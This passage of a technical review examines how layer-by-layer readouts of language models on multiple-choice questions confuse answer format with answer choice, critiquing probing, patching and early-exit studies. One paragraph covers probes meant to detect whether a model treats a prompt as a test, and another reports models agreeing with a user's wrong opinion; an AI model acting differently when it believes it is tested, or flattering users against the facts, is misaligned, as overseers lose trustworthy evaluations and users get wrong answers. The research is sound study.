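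Both studies conclude that format and choice are separable, and Yang and colleagues have the more direct evidence. They looked for attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) whose output favours the labels in general, and for heads whose output favours the correct label over the others. In Llama3-8B, disabling the 3% of heads that most favoured the labels in general cut the share of valid labels among the model's answers from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the 3% that most favoured the correct label lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. The heads that favoured labels in general also attended more to the labels in the solved examples. So in few-shot prompts, the letters may rank highest among the model's predictions largely because the model copies them from the answers in the solved examples.

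### The same questions with other labels

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested how much their curves depended on the option labels. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B the same QASC questions with letters, Arabic numerals (1 to 4) and Roman numerals (i to iv), each a single token. The jump stayed at layer 25 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report quite different accuracies around it:

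| Model | Labels | Before the jump | At the jump | At the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | A to D | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen | 1 to 4 | 31% | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen | i to iv | 27% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama | A to D | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama | 1 to 4 | 43% | 68% | 71% |
| Llama | i to iv | 42% | 56% | 73% |

When the answer options are labelled with Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen is 13 points less accurate at layer 25 but 5 points more accurate at the output. Its accuracy rises 20 points after layer 25 with Roman numerals, compared with 2 points with letters. The questions require the same knowledge in both cases, so accuracy at layer 25 must partly depend on how readily the model uses the labels. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that letters and Arabic numerals are more common than Roman numerals in the multiple-choice questions in training data.

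The 13-point difference is a little under two standard errors for separate samples of 100, and the paper doesn't give the counts needed for a paired comparison.

The test can't show whether Qwen selects an answer at a later layer with Roman numerals or only needs more layers to produce the right symbol. The hidden state at layer 25 might already encode the answer as "II", "2" or "second", but the scoring doesn't count these as "ii".

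Llama's results count against the idea that accuracy stays at chance until the decision layer. With either kind of numeral as labels, its accuracy is already 42% or 43% at layer 17, one layer earlier. A fixed preference for one label could produce this only if that label were correct on more than 40 of the 100 questions, which is very unlikely with a random answer key. More likely, the state at layer 17 already contains some information about the answer, but accuracy with letter labels doesn't show it.

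### Trained probes can learn the format too

A probe can use anything in the hidden state that varies with its training labels, including the layout of the prompt. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they treated as tests of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the questions for each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have learned to recognise the benchmark instead.

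They tested this in four stages:

1. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%. This had to happen, because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same label under two names.
2. A classifier that knew only whether a question had two or four options scored 33.3%, exactly chance. Sahoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the option count helps, but a score at chance shows no such thing. The figure itself looks wrong. Only the abductive questions had two options, so a working classifier should get all of those right and half of the rest, or 67% overall.
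3. On the two benchmarks with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so it didn't need the option count.
4. After the researchers subtracted everything a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the option count and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%.

The last stage can't support Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts removes the average difference between the three groups, which a linear probe needs. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this and leave a milder version, which would subtract only option count and response length, to future work.

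They also tried pushing hidden states from one group's average towards another's on up to 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random pushes of the same size, and 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well ($p = 0.286$). With so few questions, the test could easily miss a real effect. The study does establish that 100% probe accuracy is no evidence of separate reasoning modes when the examples of each mode come from a different benchmark.

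A better design varies format and label independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with casual chats. A probe trained on such data classified 94.5% of real user requests as tests after another model rewrote them in benchmark format. Rewriting them in a formal tone, without changing the structure, had almost no effect. When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error fell to 7.2%.

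The first probe made this error on more than 94% of the rewritten requests at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so a plot across layers would not have revealed the problem. The improved probe may still rely on a shortcut, because its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts and all the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats.

A probe for the correct letter is safer, because a format shared by all the questions can't indicate which letter is right. Format becomes a problem again when researchers compare benchmarks that use different prompts. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed for the correct option on two knowledge benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. Each pair had its own prompt template, so they ran every benchmark under both templates. They also compared the probe's accuracy with that of always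 guessing the most frequent correct letter, which is a stricter baseline than 25% if the answer key is uneven.

### Controls for an accuracy curve

Researchers can check a multiple-choice curve for the format confound with a few extra runs. These invented figures show how some of the checks work together:

| Layer | Option mass | Full-vocabulary accuracy | Option-restricted accuracy | Option-restricted accuracy without the question |
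|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 14 | 70% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| 18 | 97% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| 22 | 98% | 80% | 80% | 39% |

Full-vocabulary accuracy begins to rise by layer 14, but only because the answer letters have become likely. The rise at layer 18 involves choosing between the letters, but the model does this almost as well when the question is left out of the prompt. The question first makes a clear difference at layer 22.

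The option mass, which is the total probability of the option letters, shows whether full-vocabulary accuracy rises at the same layers where the readout begins to produce the answer format. If the mass is high but accuracy is near chance, the readout favours option letters but not the correct one. A plot of how often each letter ranks highest is also useful, because a layer that always favours A can have high mass too. Low mass is not a reason to discard a layer.

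Scoring only the answer options removes any effect of the format that all four letters share, because raising their logits by the same amount doesn't change which one is highest. It doesn't remove a preference for one letter, and it misses an answer that the hidden state represents only as content, such as "iron" without "B". *When Models Decide and When They Bind (2026)* looks for such content with probes at the positions of the options.

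**Changing the symbols** tests whether a curve depends on one familiar set of labels. It doesn't if the curve keeps its shape with numerals, or with the unusual symbols that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. If the curve moves, as Qwen's did, the model may be selecting its answer later, or only producing the symbol for it later. When the readout is a probe, small changes of wording should be tested too, because *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that readouts of whether a statement is true became less accurate after superficial rewording, regardless of the probing method, dataset or model.

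Adding up scores over several shuffled orders of the options cancels letter bias, but comparing two orders layer by layer also shows whether a layer's top answer depends on the option's letter or its text. The test moves every option along by one place and counts how often the same text scores highest in both orders. With four options, a layer whose top answer is always A gets 0%, random choice gives 25%, and a ranking based entirely on the texts gives 100%. A high percentage doesn't show why that text scores highest, which might just be because it is the longest option.

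Running the same readout on the options alone, with the question removed, gives a baseline that can be well above 25%. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested the final answers of 12 models this way on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. On SuperGPQA, some models that answered without reasoning first did about as well without the question as with it. The accuracies of around 40% on SuperGPQA in the decision-layer study therefore don't show by themselves that the model used the question.

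Accuracy above the options-only baseline shows that the question helps the model answer. A model that only matches the baseline may still be using knowledge, because it can sometimes infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning of models that tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where the model then answered correctly, but in only 9% of the cases where it answered wrongly. Subtracting the options-only score from an accuracy curve would therefore remove some real knowledge along with the shortcuts.

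One check is to ask an open question about the same fact. The prompt can ask what Earth's core mainly consists of without listing any options, and the researcher can compare the readout's scores for the first tokens of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz". Chance accuracy stays at 25%, provided the four first tokens differ. If "iron" scores highest, the result can't come from option letters or clues in the list.

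Results can differ considerably between multiple-choice and open questions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, gave five models the same items in both formats. The open answer was partly correct in 39% of cases. In the rest, the models succeeded in both formats (21% of all cases), only in multiple choice (19%), only in the open format (6%), or in neither (15%). When the open answer failed, the multiple-choice answer was still right more than half the time. The options can also mislead models. On one item, all five answered the open question correctly, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

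If accuracy rises at an earlier layer for the open question than for the letter, this would suggest, but would not prove, that the knowledge is available before the model can produce the matching letter. The two prompts differ, and the model may reach the answer differently for each. If accuracy on the open question stays at chance, the model may lack the fact, or it may pick out the answer only when it is listed among the options.

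## Choosing an option and naming its letter

Measuring accuracy by letter can also make a model appear to choose its answer at a later layer than it does. To answer the question about Earth's core with "B", the model has to pick iron, match it to its letter and bring that letter to the final position. If the model picks iron by layer 12 but B becomes the highest-scoring letter only at layer 20, letter accuracy may stay near chance for the eight layers in between.

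Matching an option to its letter is called symbol binding, a term from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson and Wingate, 2022). Robinson and Wingate measured it by presenting each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and calculating the share of orders in which the model picked the answer text it chose most often. A model that always picks the same text scores 100%, even if that text is wrong. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each text is labeled A in 6 of the 24 orders.

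A model can have some of the knowledge a question tests without being able to name the letter of the right option. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when answers were scored by letter and 32% when they were scored by option text, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65%. The smaller model also did no better than guessing on a test that only required finding the option that contained a given word.

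Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that raise the right letter's logit in the larger model, which has 80 layers. Some of these, which they called correct-letter heads, attend from the final position to the letter of the right option and copy it. The most influential one, in layer 40, seems to rely on a head in layer 24 that brings information from the right option's text to the final position. If so, the content arrives 16 layers before the letter, but they describe this link as preliminary. They also proposed that the heads find the letter by its place in the list, but this explained only part of the heads' behaviour when random capital letters replaced A to D.

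### The place in the list comes before the letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues began the layer-by-layer study of this process in open models. They tested Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag. They also built a task called Colors, in which the prompt contains the answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and four colours follow as options. Every model named the right colour without the options, so mistakes on Colors come from the multiple-choice format. Olmo scored 100% on Colors, 62% on HellaSwag and 54% on MMLU, which suggests that the format does not cause most of its mistakes on the two benchmarks.

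Olmo's base model learned this skill abruptly, with its accuracy on Colors rising from near chance to almost 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, out of about 652,000. A letter-based accuracy curve from a checkpoint before this rise would have been flat, even though the answer was in the prompt.

Wiegreffe and colleagues combined the logit lens with activation patching at the final position. For patching, they ran the same question twice with the right option under different letters, such as A and then B. They moved the final-position state from one run into the other after a given layer and recorded which letter the model then favoured. In Olmo, whose 32 layers they number from 0, patching switched the answer to Colors questions only from layer 24 onwards. The logit lens shows the largest gains only at layers 26 and 29, so a lens-based curve would lag behind the patching results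 by at least two layers. The other two models also had only a few decisive layers, but at different depths.

The switch at layer 24 came from the attention block, mainly from a single head. In later layers, attention raised the right letter above the other three, while the MLP block at layer 29 raised all four letters about equally. So, of the two margins from the previous section, the attention blocks increased the choice margin and this MLP block mostly increased the format margin.

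These patches don't show what layer 24 encodes, because an option that moves from A to B also moves from first to second place. Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between prompts that kept the options in place but labelled them with numerals in one and letters in the other. In this test, the decisive layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the option's place in the list and layer 29 the symbol itself. This would explain why patches at earlier layers had no effect, since a state that encodes only "second" leads to B in a prompt with letters, whichever prompt it came from. If they are right, the final position encodes Olmo's choice five layers before it encodes the letter.

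In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction with prompts that differed in both the place of the right option and the letters. Suppose the right option is second and labelled B in one prompt, and third and labelled X in the other. If a patch from the second prompt into the first carries the place, the model should output the first prompt's third letter, C. If it carries the letter, the model should output X. They used a method that learns which directions in the hidden state to swap. At the best layer, the output matched the prediction for a change of place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In Gemma 2, this worked in the middle layers, first at the letter of the right option and then at the final position.

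A model may use more than an option's position to find its letter. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how models retrieve paired items from a prompt, proposes that they also use the items' content. For example, a model could retrieve the letter paired with "iron" instead of the second letter.

Unusual labels can delay the letter further. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the labels in the prompt, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Olmo did not do this with the numerals 1 to 4. Researchers who score only Q, Z, R and X could miss a choice that the model has already made. They can check by also scoring A to D by position. If B leads at layer 26 when the right option is second, the model has probably chosen that option but not yet switched to its label.

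The patching and lens results cover only questions that the models answered correctly, so they show how a correct answer develops but not how accuracy changes. They also come only from the final position, where the choice begins to control the output at layer 24. The model may have made the choice in an earlier layer at another position.

### Reading the options themselves

What a state can contain depends on how much of the prompt the model has read by that position. In the example about Earth's core, the question comes first and the options follow:

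| State read | What the model has read by then | What the state can encode |
|---|---|---|
| The letter B | The question and option A | B's place in the list, and how well basalt fits |
| The end of option B | The question and options A and B | How well iron fits, and that its letter is B |
| The end of the last option | The question and all four options | Which option fits best |
| The final position | The whole prompt | Which letter to output |

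In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt studied the last three of these positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test, and 100 colour questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

A linear probe was trained to predict whether each option was correct, using the hidden state at the line break after that option. The highest-scoring option counted as the probe's answer. On ARC-Easy questions not used in training, the probe was weak in early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed accurate through the last layer. Without further training, it also chose correctly every time when the options were colours, from layer 12 onwards in Llama and from layer 20 onwards in Qwen.

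The right colour is the only option that appears in the question, which makes the perfect score on colours less impressive. A probe that measured only how closely each option matches the question would get every item right. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the probe had to predict the correct option or the one the model would choose, although the two are probably the same on most questions this easy.

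Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on states from tokens after the list to pick the winner among the four options. At the line break after the last option, the probe was already accurate in middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy was low until late layers, where it rose sharply.

In ordinary prompts, the second option is always B, so this probe could be detecting either the place or the letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the texts where they were. In "(C) basalt, (A) iron, (D) magma, (B) quartz", for example, the right option is still second but its letter is now A. At the end of the list, the probe still identified the right option's place in middle layers, but it failed at every layer when scored against the new letter. Near the output, it identified the letter almost perfectly in late layers but failed on the place.

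A curve of letter accuracy at the final position would therefore not show a choice that a probe can already decode elsewhere. The shuffling test does not rule out that the letter is also present at the end of the list. The probe was trained on prompts where place and letter always agreed, so it may have relied on place alone. Training a new probe on shuffled labels would show whether the letter is there too.

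### Changing an option's score

Wong and colleagues also tested whether the models use the scores that the first probe detects. Suppose the original prompt has "(A) white", which is correct, and "(C) black". They made one altered version by swapping the two texts and another by swapping the two letters. Both swaps made C the correct answer. At the line breaks after these two options, they replaced the probe's score with the score from the original run and left the rest of the state unchanged. They matched line breaks between the original and altered prompts either by text (white with white) or by letter (A with A).

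The measure, called faithfulness, is the share of the original answer's logit that the patch restores. If $z$ is the logit of the original answer, here A, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{altered}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{altered}}}.$$

A patch scores 0 if it has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the logit. The table also includes patches that replaced the whole state at the line breaks.

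| Patch | Line breaks matched by | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score only | Text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe score only | Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state | Text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Patching the score worked only when the line breaks were matched by letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that the score is tied to the letter, but the same result would follow if the score measured only whether an option is right. White is correct in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one high score with another and should change nothing. Matching by letter gives white's high score from the original prompt to black, which is now labelled A, so black would look like the right option and the model would favour A.

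On this reading, the experiment is good evidence that the models use the option scores to choose their answer. Changing one direction in the hidden state restored 75% to 87% of the logit in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen.

The whole-state patches suggest that some of the binding also happens early. When Wong and colleagues swapped the letters and matched by text, only the option's letter differed between the prompts, not its text or place. The patch still fully restored A in Llama, although white was now labelled C. The state at the end of the option must therefore have included the letter A, and later layers must have used it. Late layers may mainly transfer the chosen option's letter to the final position.

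The evidence that models choose a winner at the end of the list is weaker. Probes can read the winner there, but patching doesn't show that the model uses this information at that point. Patching the directions used by the winner probe had almost no effect there or at the word "Answer", and a large effect only at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer. The model may not compare the options until then, or it may choose a winner earlier but store the information at several positions, so that changing one of them has little effect.

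Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a mechanism that fits the first explanation. They gave models factual questions with and without a misleading passage and looked for the attention heads that changed the answer. In Llama 3, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. It copies the option it attends to, which depends largely on a single direction in the states at the options. The misleading passage changes the answer by changing the options' values along this direction. The states showed little grouping by answer before this head and formed four separate clusters after it.

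Layer 17 is close to layer 18, where letter accuracy jumped in Llama-3.1-8B. The jump may therefore mark where the final position receives a choice based on scores computed earlier at the options. Sun and colleagues found similar heads in Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, but did not compare them with accuracy curves.

### Can the options always carry the answer?

Some researchers describe the score at an option as a "correct answer" feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a question about the year World War II ended. The features were active on the option 1945, labelled B, and made attention heads more likely to attend to it. When the researchers suppressed the features there and added them to another option, the model's answer changed to match. This is direct evidence that the features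 affect the answer, but it comes from a single example.

A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that models must have another way to choose. If a question asks which of the listed hands would win at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't judge the first option before it has read the second. If the question comes after the options, the model can't judge any of them while reading the list. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8% of ARC-Easy questions correctly when the options came first, compared with 98.6% when the question came first.

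This argument rules out correct-answer features as the only mechanism, and the author also doubts that they are the main one. In three combinations of Llama model and task, the attention heads that contribute most directly to the right letter's logit were nearly the same whether the question came first or last. But these heads belong to the last step, naming the letter, and a model could use that same step after two different ways of choosing an option. The author acknowledges that a correct-answer mechanism might work through indirect effects or use the same heads.

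The post also calls the loss of accuracy with the question last "pretty small", but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one set of questions. Such a large drop would make sense if the model normally scores the options as it reads them, although unfamiliarity with the format could also explain it. The comparison of heads covers only models that scored above 90% in both orders, so it leaves out the models that depend most on having the question first.

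### Which position to measure

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured all their option scores at the position where the model gives its answer. Their decision layer therefore shows when the letter becomes readable at that position, but the model may have chosen the option in an earlier layer. To find out when the choice happens, researchers also need to read the positions of the options or look for the option's text.

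The logit lens is poorly suited to the option positions. The state at the end of option B, iron, predicts the label of option C, which comes next in the prompt, so its top tokens are weak evidence of whether iron is correct. Researchers need a trained probe instead, with the usual controls, and should shuffle the letters to test whether the probe tracks an option's position or its letter.

Scoring the option texts at the final position takes less work. The logit lens can compare the first tokens of the four texts, as in the open-question check, on the same run that yields the letter scores. If "iron" leads from layer 15 and B from layer 20, the model probably favoured the right content before it could name the letter. If "iron" never leads, the result is inconclusive, because a model can output a letter without first making the option's text likely.

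Layer numbers can be compared across positions, because attention carries information from one layer only to the same or later positions in the next. If a probe can read the choice at the end of an option after layer 12, the final position can receive it from layer 13 onwards. If the letter curve rises at layer 20, there is a gap of up to eight layers between the two. The gap alone doesn't show that the model used the early information, so researchers would still have to patch the option positions to see whether the answer changes.

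Another check is to move the question to the end of the prompt. The states at the options then can't depend on the question, so a probe there should do no better than one given the options alone. If it still scores well above that baseline, the score probably reflects clues in the option texts or a fault in the test. This check works best with models that answer well in both orders. In other models, the letter curve may also drop because they handle the new format poorly.

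## Answers that are right midway and wrong at the end

On some prompts, accuracy can rise through the middle of the network and fall again before the output. Reporting only the onset layer, where the answer first becomes correct, can hide this later drop. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that contain wrong information.

### Examples with the wrong labels

In 2023, Halawi and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work. Each prompt contained labeled examples of a classification task, such as news stories with their topics, followed by a new text to classify. The example labels were all correct in one version and permuted in the other, so that every sports story might be labeled "Business". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true class.

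Halawi and colleagues used 11 models and 14 datasets, ranging from film reviews to hate speech, with up to 40 examples per prompt. They read each layer with the logit lens and scored it by calibrated accuracy.

With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, a 28-layer model, was 28 percentage points less accurate at its final layer when the examples had permuted labels than when they had correct ones. On tasks with more than two classes, it increasingly chose the label the permutation assigned, so it was copying the pattern and not just guessing.

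In early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt. Then the curves parted, with accuracy rising for correct labels and falling for permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues call this point the critical layer, and date it by the first layer at which the gap between the curves reaches half its final size:

$$\min\left\{l : \text{gap}_l \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}_L\right\}, \qquad \text{gap}_l = \text{acc}_l^{\text{correct}} - \text{acc}_l^{\text{permuted}}.$$

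In GPT-J, the curves diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They diverged at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. With permuted labels, layer 16 of GPT-J was more accurate than the output on all but one dataset, and layer 19 of Llama-2-7B was more accurate than the output on all 14 datasets.

The effect depends on the prompt's layout. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 layouts for one set of film reviews. Accuracy rose and then fell with ten of them but not with four others, and the remaining layout gave poor accuracy even with correct labels.

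Middle layers also beat the output when the example labels were random. Random labels left no rule to follow, so the output's errors there can't be explained as the model doing what the prompt asks, as they could be with permuted labels. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", middle layers no longer did better than chance. This suggests that the middle layers rely on what the label words ordinarily mean, while later layers give more weight to the examples.

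### Removing layers and attention heads

Halawi and colleagues then set parts of GPT-J to zero after layer 16. These are the average accuracies over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Parts set to zero | Permuted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All later layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Later attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Later MLP blocks only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

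The 47.7% result adds no independent evidence, because zeroing every later layer is the same calculation as applying the logit lens at layer 16. Removing only the later attention heads does provide independent evidence, because the later MLP blocks still run and the answer comes from the model's actual last step. If the lens had merely made layer 16 look too accurate, removing those heads would not have raised output accuracy by 10 points. Removing the MLP blocks made almost no difference, so GPT-J's fall in accuracy comes mainly from late attention.

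In a narrower test, Halawi and colleagues removed only five heads, about 1% of the total. They chose them on a toy task, by how strongly each head attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. If the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head attends to those labels when the model reaches "beet". The five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

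Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and permuted labels on average, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The toy task was not among the 14 datasets, so the heads seem to copy labels in general. They also account for most of late attention's effect on the gap, since removing all the later heads closes only about 40% of the gap in the table.

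That leaves most of the gap unexplained. The gap is already 16 points at layer 16, which comes before all the layers ablated in the table. Zeroing a head can also disrupt later layers by giving them states unlike those they normally receive, so Halawi and colleagues suggest substituting the head's average output instead. The result also varies between models. With permuted labels, removing late heads raised accuracy by 4.1 points in GPT2-XL but lowered it by 0.8 points in GPT-NeoX, a drop within sampling error.

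### Tests on newer models

Misleading examples also make newer models answer wrongly, but it is harder to show that their earlier layers favoured the right answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. At most 12% of the final answers were correct. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens favoured "dog" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11 (counting from 0) and on none by layer 14.

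Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. But every scored item was a dog, so a lens that always favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 would also score 100%. In the control, where the example labels were balanced, accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49%, roughly chance for two labels. Liu argues that comparing the two conditions controls for any bias in the lens, but a fixed bias would produce the same 100% in both. Scoring cats as well as dogs at each layer would distinguish the two explanations.

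Liu's patching results are stronger. Copying attention outputs at five layers from runs with correctly labelled examples closed 89% of the gap in the probability of "dog". This shows that the examples influence the answer through those layers, but not that the answer was correct before them.

Two curves can also diverge without either one falling. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to MMLU questions. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to make a clear difference around layers 16 to 19. The correct option never gained a strong lead when the opinion was present, so the model seems not to have formed the right answer at all. Wang and colleagues also swapped states between runs with and without the opinion, but they did this at the last layer,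 layer 32. A swap there can change the answer no matter where in the network the opinion took effect.

Some studies report a decline even when the prompt is not misleading. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and final accuracy was close to the 33% chance level. Probes could read the count from early and middle layers, while MLP blocks in the last two layers reduced support for the correct answer. But Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to most questions. A late block that always favours "1" would put the correct answer at a disadvantage on the two-thirds of prompts where the answer is 2 or 3, even if the block did not respond to the count.

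Removing a layer that contributes to an error does not always restore the right answer. In one test in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), zeroing such a layer changed the answer from 8 to 16, but never to the correct 10.

*CoRect* (2026) looked at questions where the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. In 282 of 500 cases, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the output. In 128 of these, it lost first place only at the last layer. The total of 282 includes right answers at any layer, so it is a much weaker result than high accuracy at one layer. An early-exit rule could recover all 282 answers only if, in each case, it exited at a layer where the right answer ranked first.

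Late layers can also correct mistakes. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of prompts with a small difference, such as a negation, that reverses the answer. Middle layers often favoured the wrong answer and late layers corrected it. When Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. The answer changed on 11% of the items where the middle layers had favoured the wrong answer most strongly, and on none of those where they had favoured it least.

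Deng also found that the logit lens can exaggerate such reversals. Deng checked the lens by inserting middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and measuring which answer they made the model favour. For Llama, the lens showed a lean of 0.72 towards the wrong answer, but this test showed a lean of only 0.023. A lens curve that falls late in the network needs the same kind of check.

Many errors involve no reversal. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 recordings that a model got right from the sound but wrong from its own written caption alone. The wrong idea typically became dominant at about the depth where right answers first appear, and later layers never corrected it. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that right and wrong answers settle at similar layers.

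### A nine-point fall on 100 questions

In the decision-layer study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on SuperGPQA was 41% at layer 23 and 32% at the output. This 9-point drop could easily be noise. If the two figures came from separate samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 6.8 points.

The questions were the same at both layers, so a paired comparison is better. The study doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction, but its other figures narrow the range. At layer 23, the letter that Llama finally chose had an average rank of 1.58, with a standard deviation of 0.89. Since ranks run only from 1 to 4, the leading letter must have changed on roughly 30 to 40 questions between layer 23 and the output. Here are three ways in which that could produce a nine-point fall:

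| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | How often chance gives a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 17 | 8 | 11% |
| 24 | 15 | 20% |

(The remaining changes would be from one wrong letter to another.)

Only the first would be strong evidence of a decline, and it would require more than 20 changes between wrong letters without any from wrong to right. The nine-point fall is also the only fall of more than one point among the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the most extreme of 16 results is more likely to be a fluke. After further training, Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA rose from 31% at its decision layer to 40% at the output. The fall is therefore probably noise.

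GPT-J's drop in accuracy with permuted labels is much better established. Accuracy is 10 points lower at the output than at layer 16, a difference of about five standard errors even without pairing, and it falls on nearly every dataset.

### How often an early answer can replace the final one

If a middle layer is sometimes more accurate than the output, stopping there, called early exit, might save computation and improve the answer. In GPT-J, stopping at layer 16 raised accuracy by 10 points with permuted labels and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct ones. But the model only had to produce one label per prompt in that test, and early exit is much less promising when newer models have to generate text.

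In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models stop once a layer's logits were similar enough to the final ones. A real system could not use this rule, because it would have to compute the final logits first, but it gives a generous estimate of what confidence-based methods might achieve. For each model, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about 5 points. They used 100 prompts each from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

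| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer fewer opportunities for early exit. The Llama results support this, but gpt-oss-20B, released in 2025, skipped more layers than any other model tested. It is also an exception to their finding that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their network for each token, are less suitable for early exit.

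These figures are also not a true upper limit, because the logits for the whole vocabulary can still differ considerably when the right token already ranks first. When only the option letters counted, as in the decision-layer study, Qwen3-4B could do without 31% of its layers with little loss.

A trained readout makes early exit possible far more often than the model's untrained unembedding does. In September 2026, Kaplan tested both halfway through a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. He counted a token as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the full model's probability. The untrained unembedding gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 61% to 78% for a trained matrix. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 96% of tokens could exit at half depth on arithmetic problems, but only 8% could in explanations in Chinese.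 In both cases, about 90% of the early tokens were acceptable.

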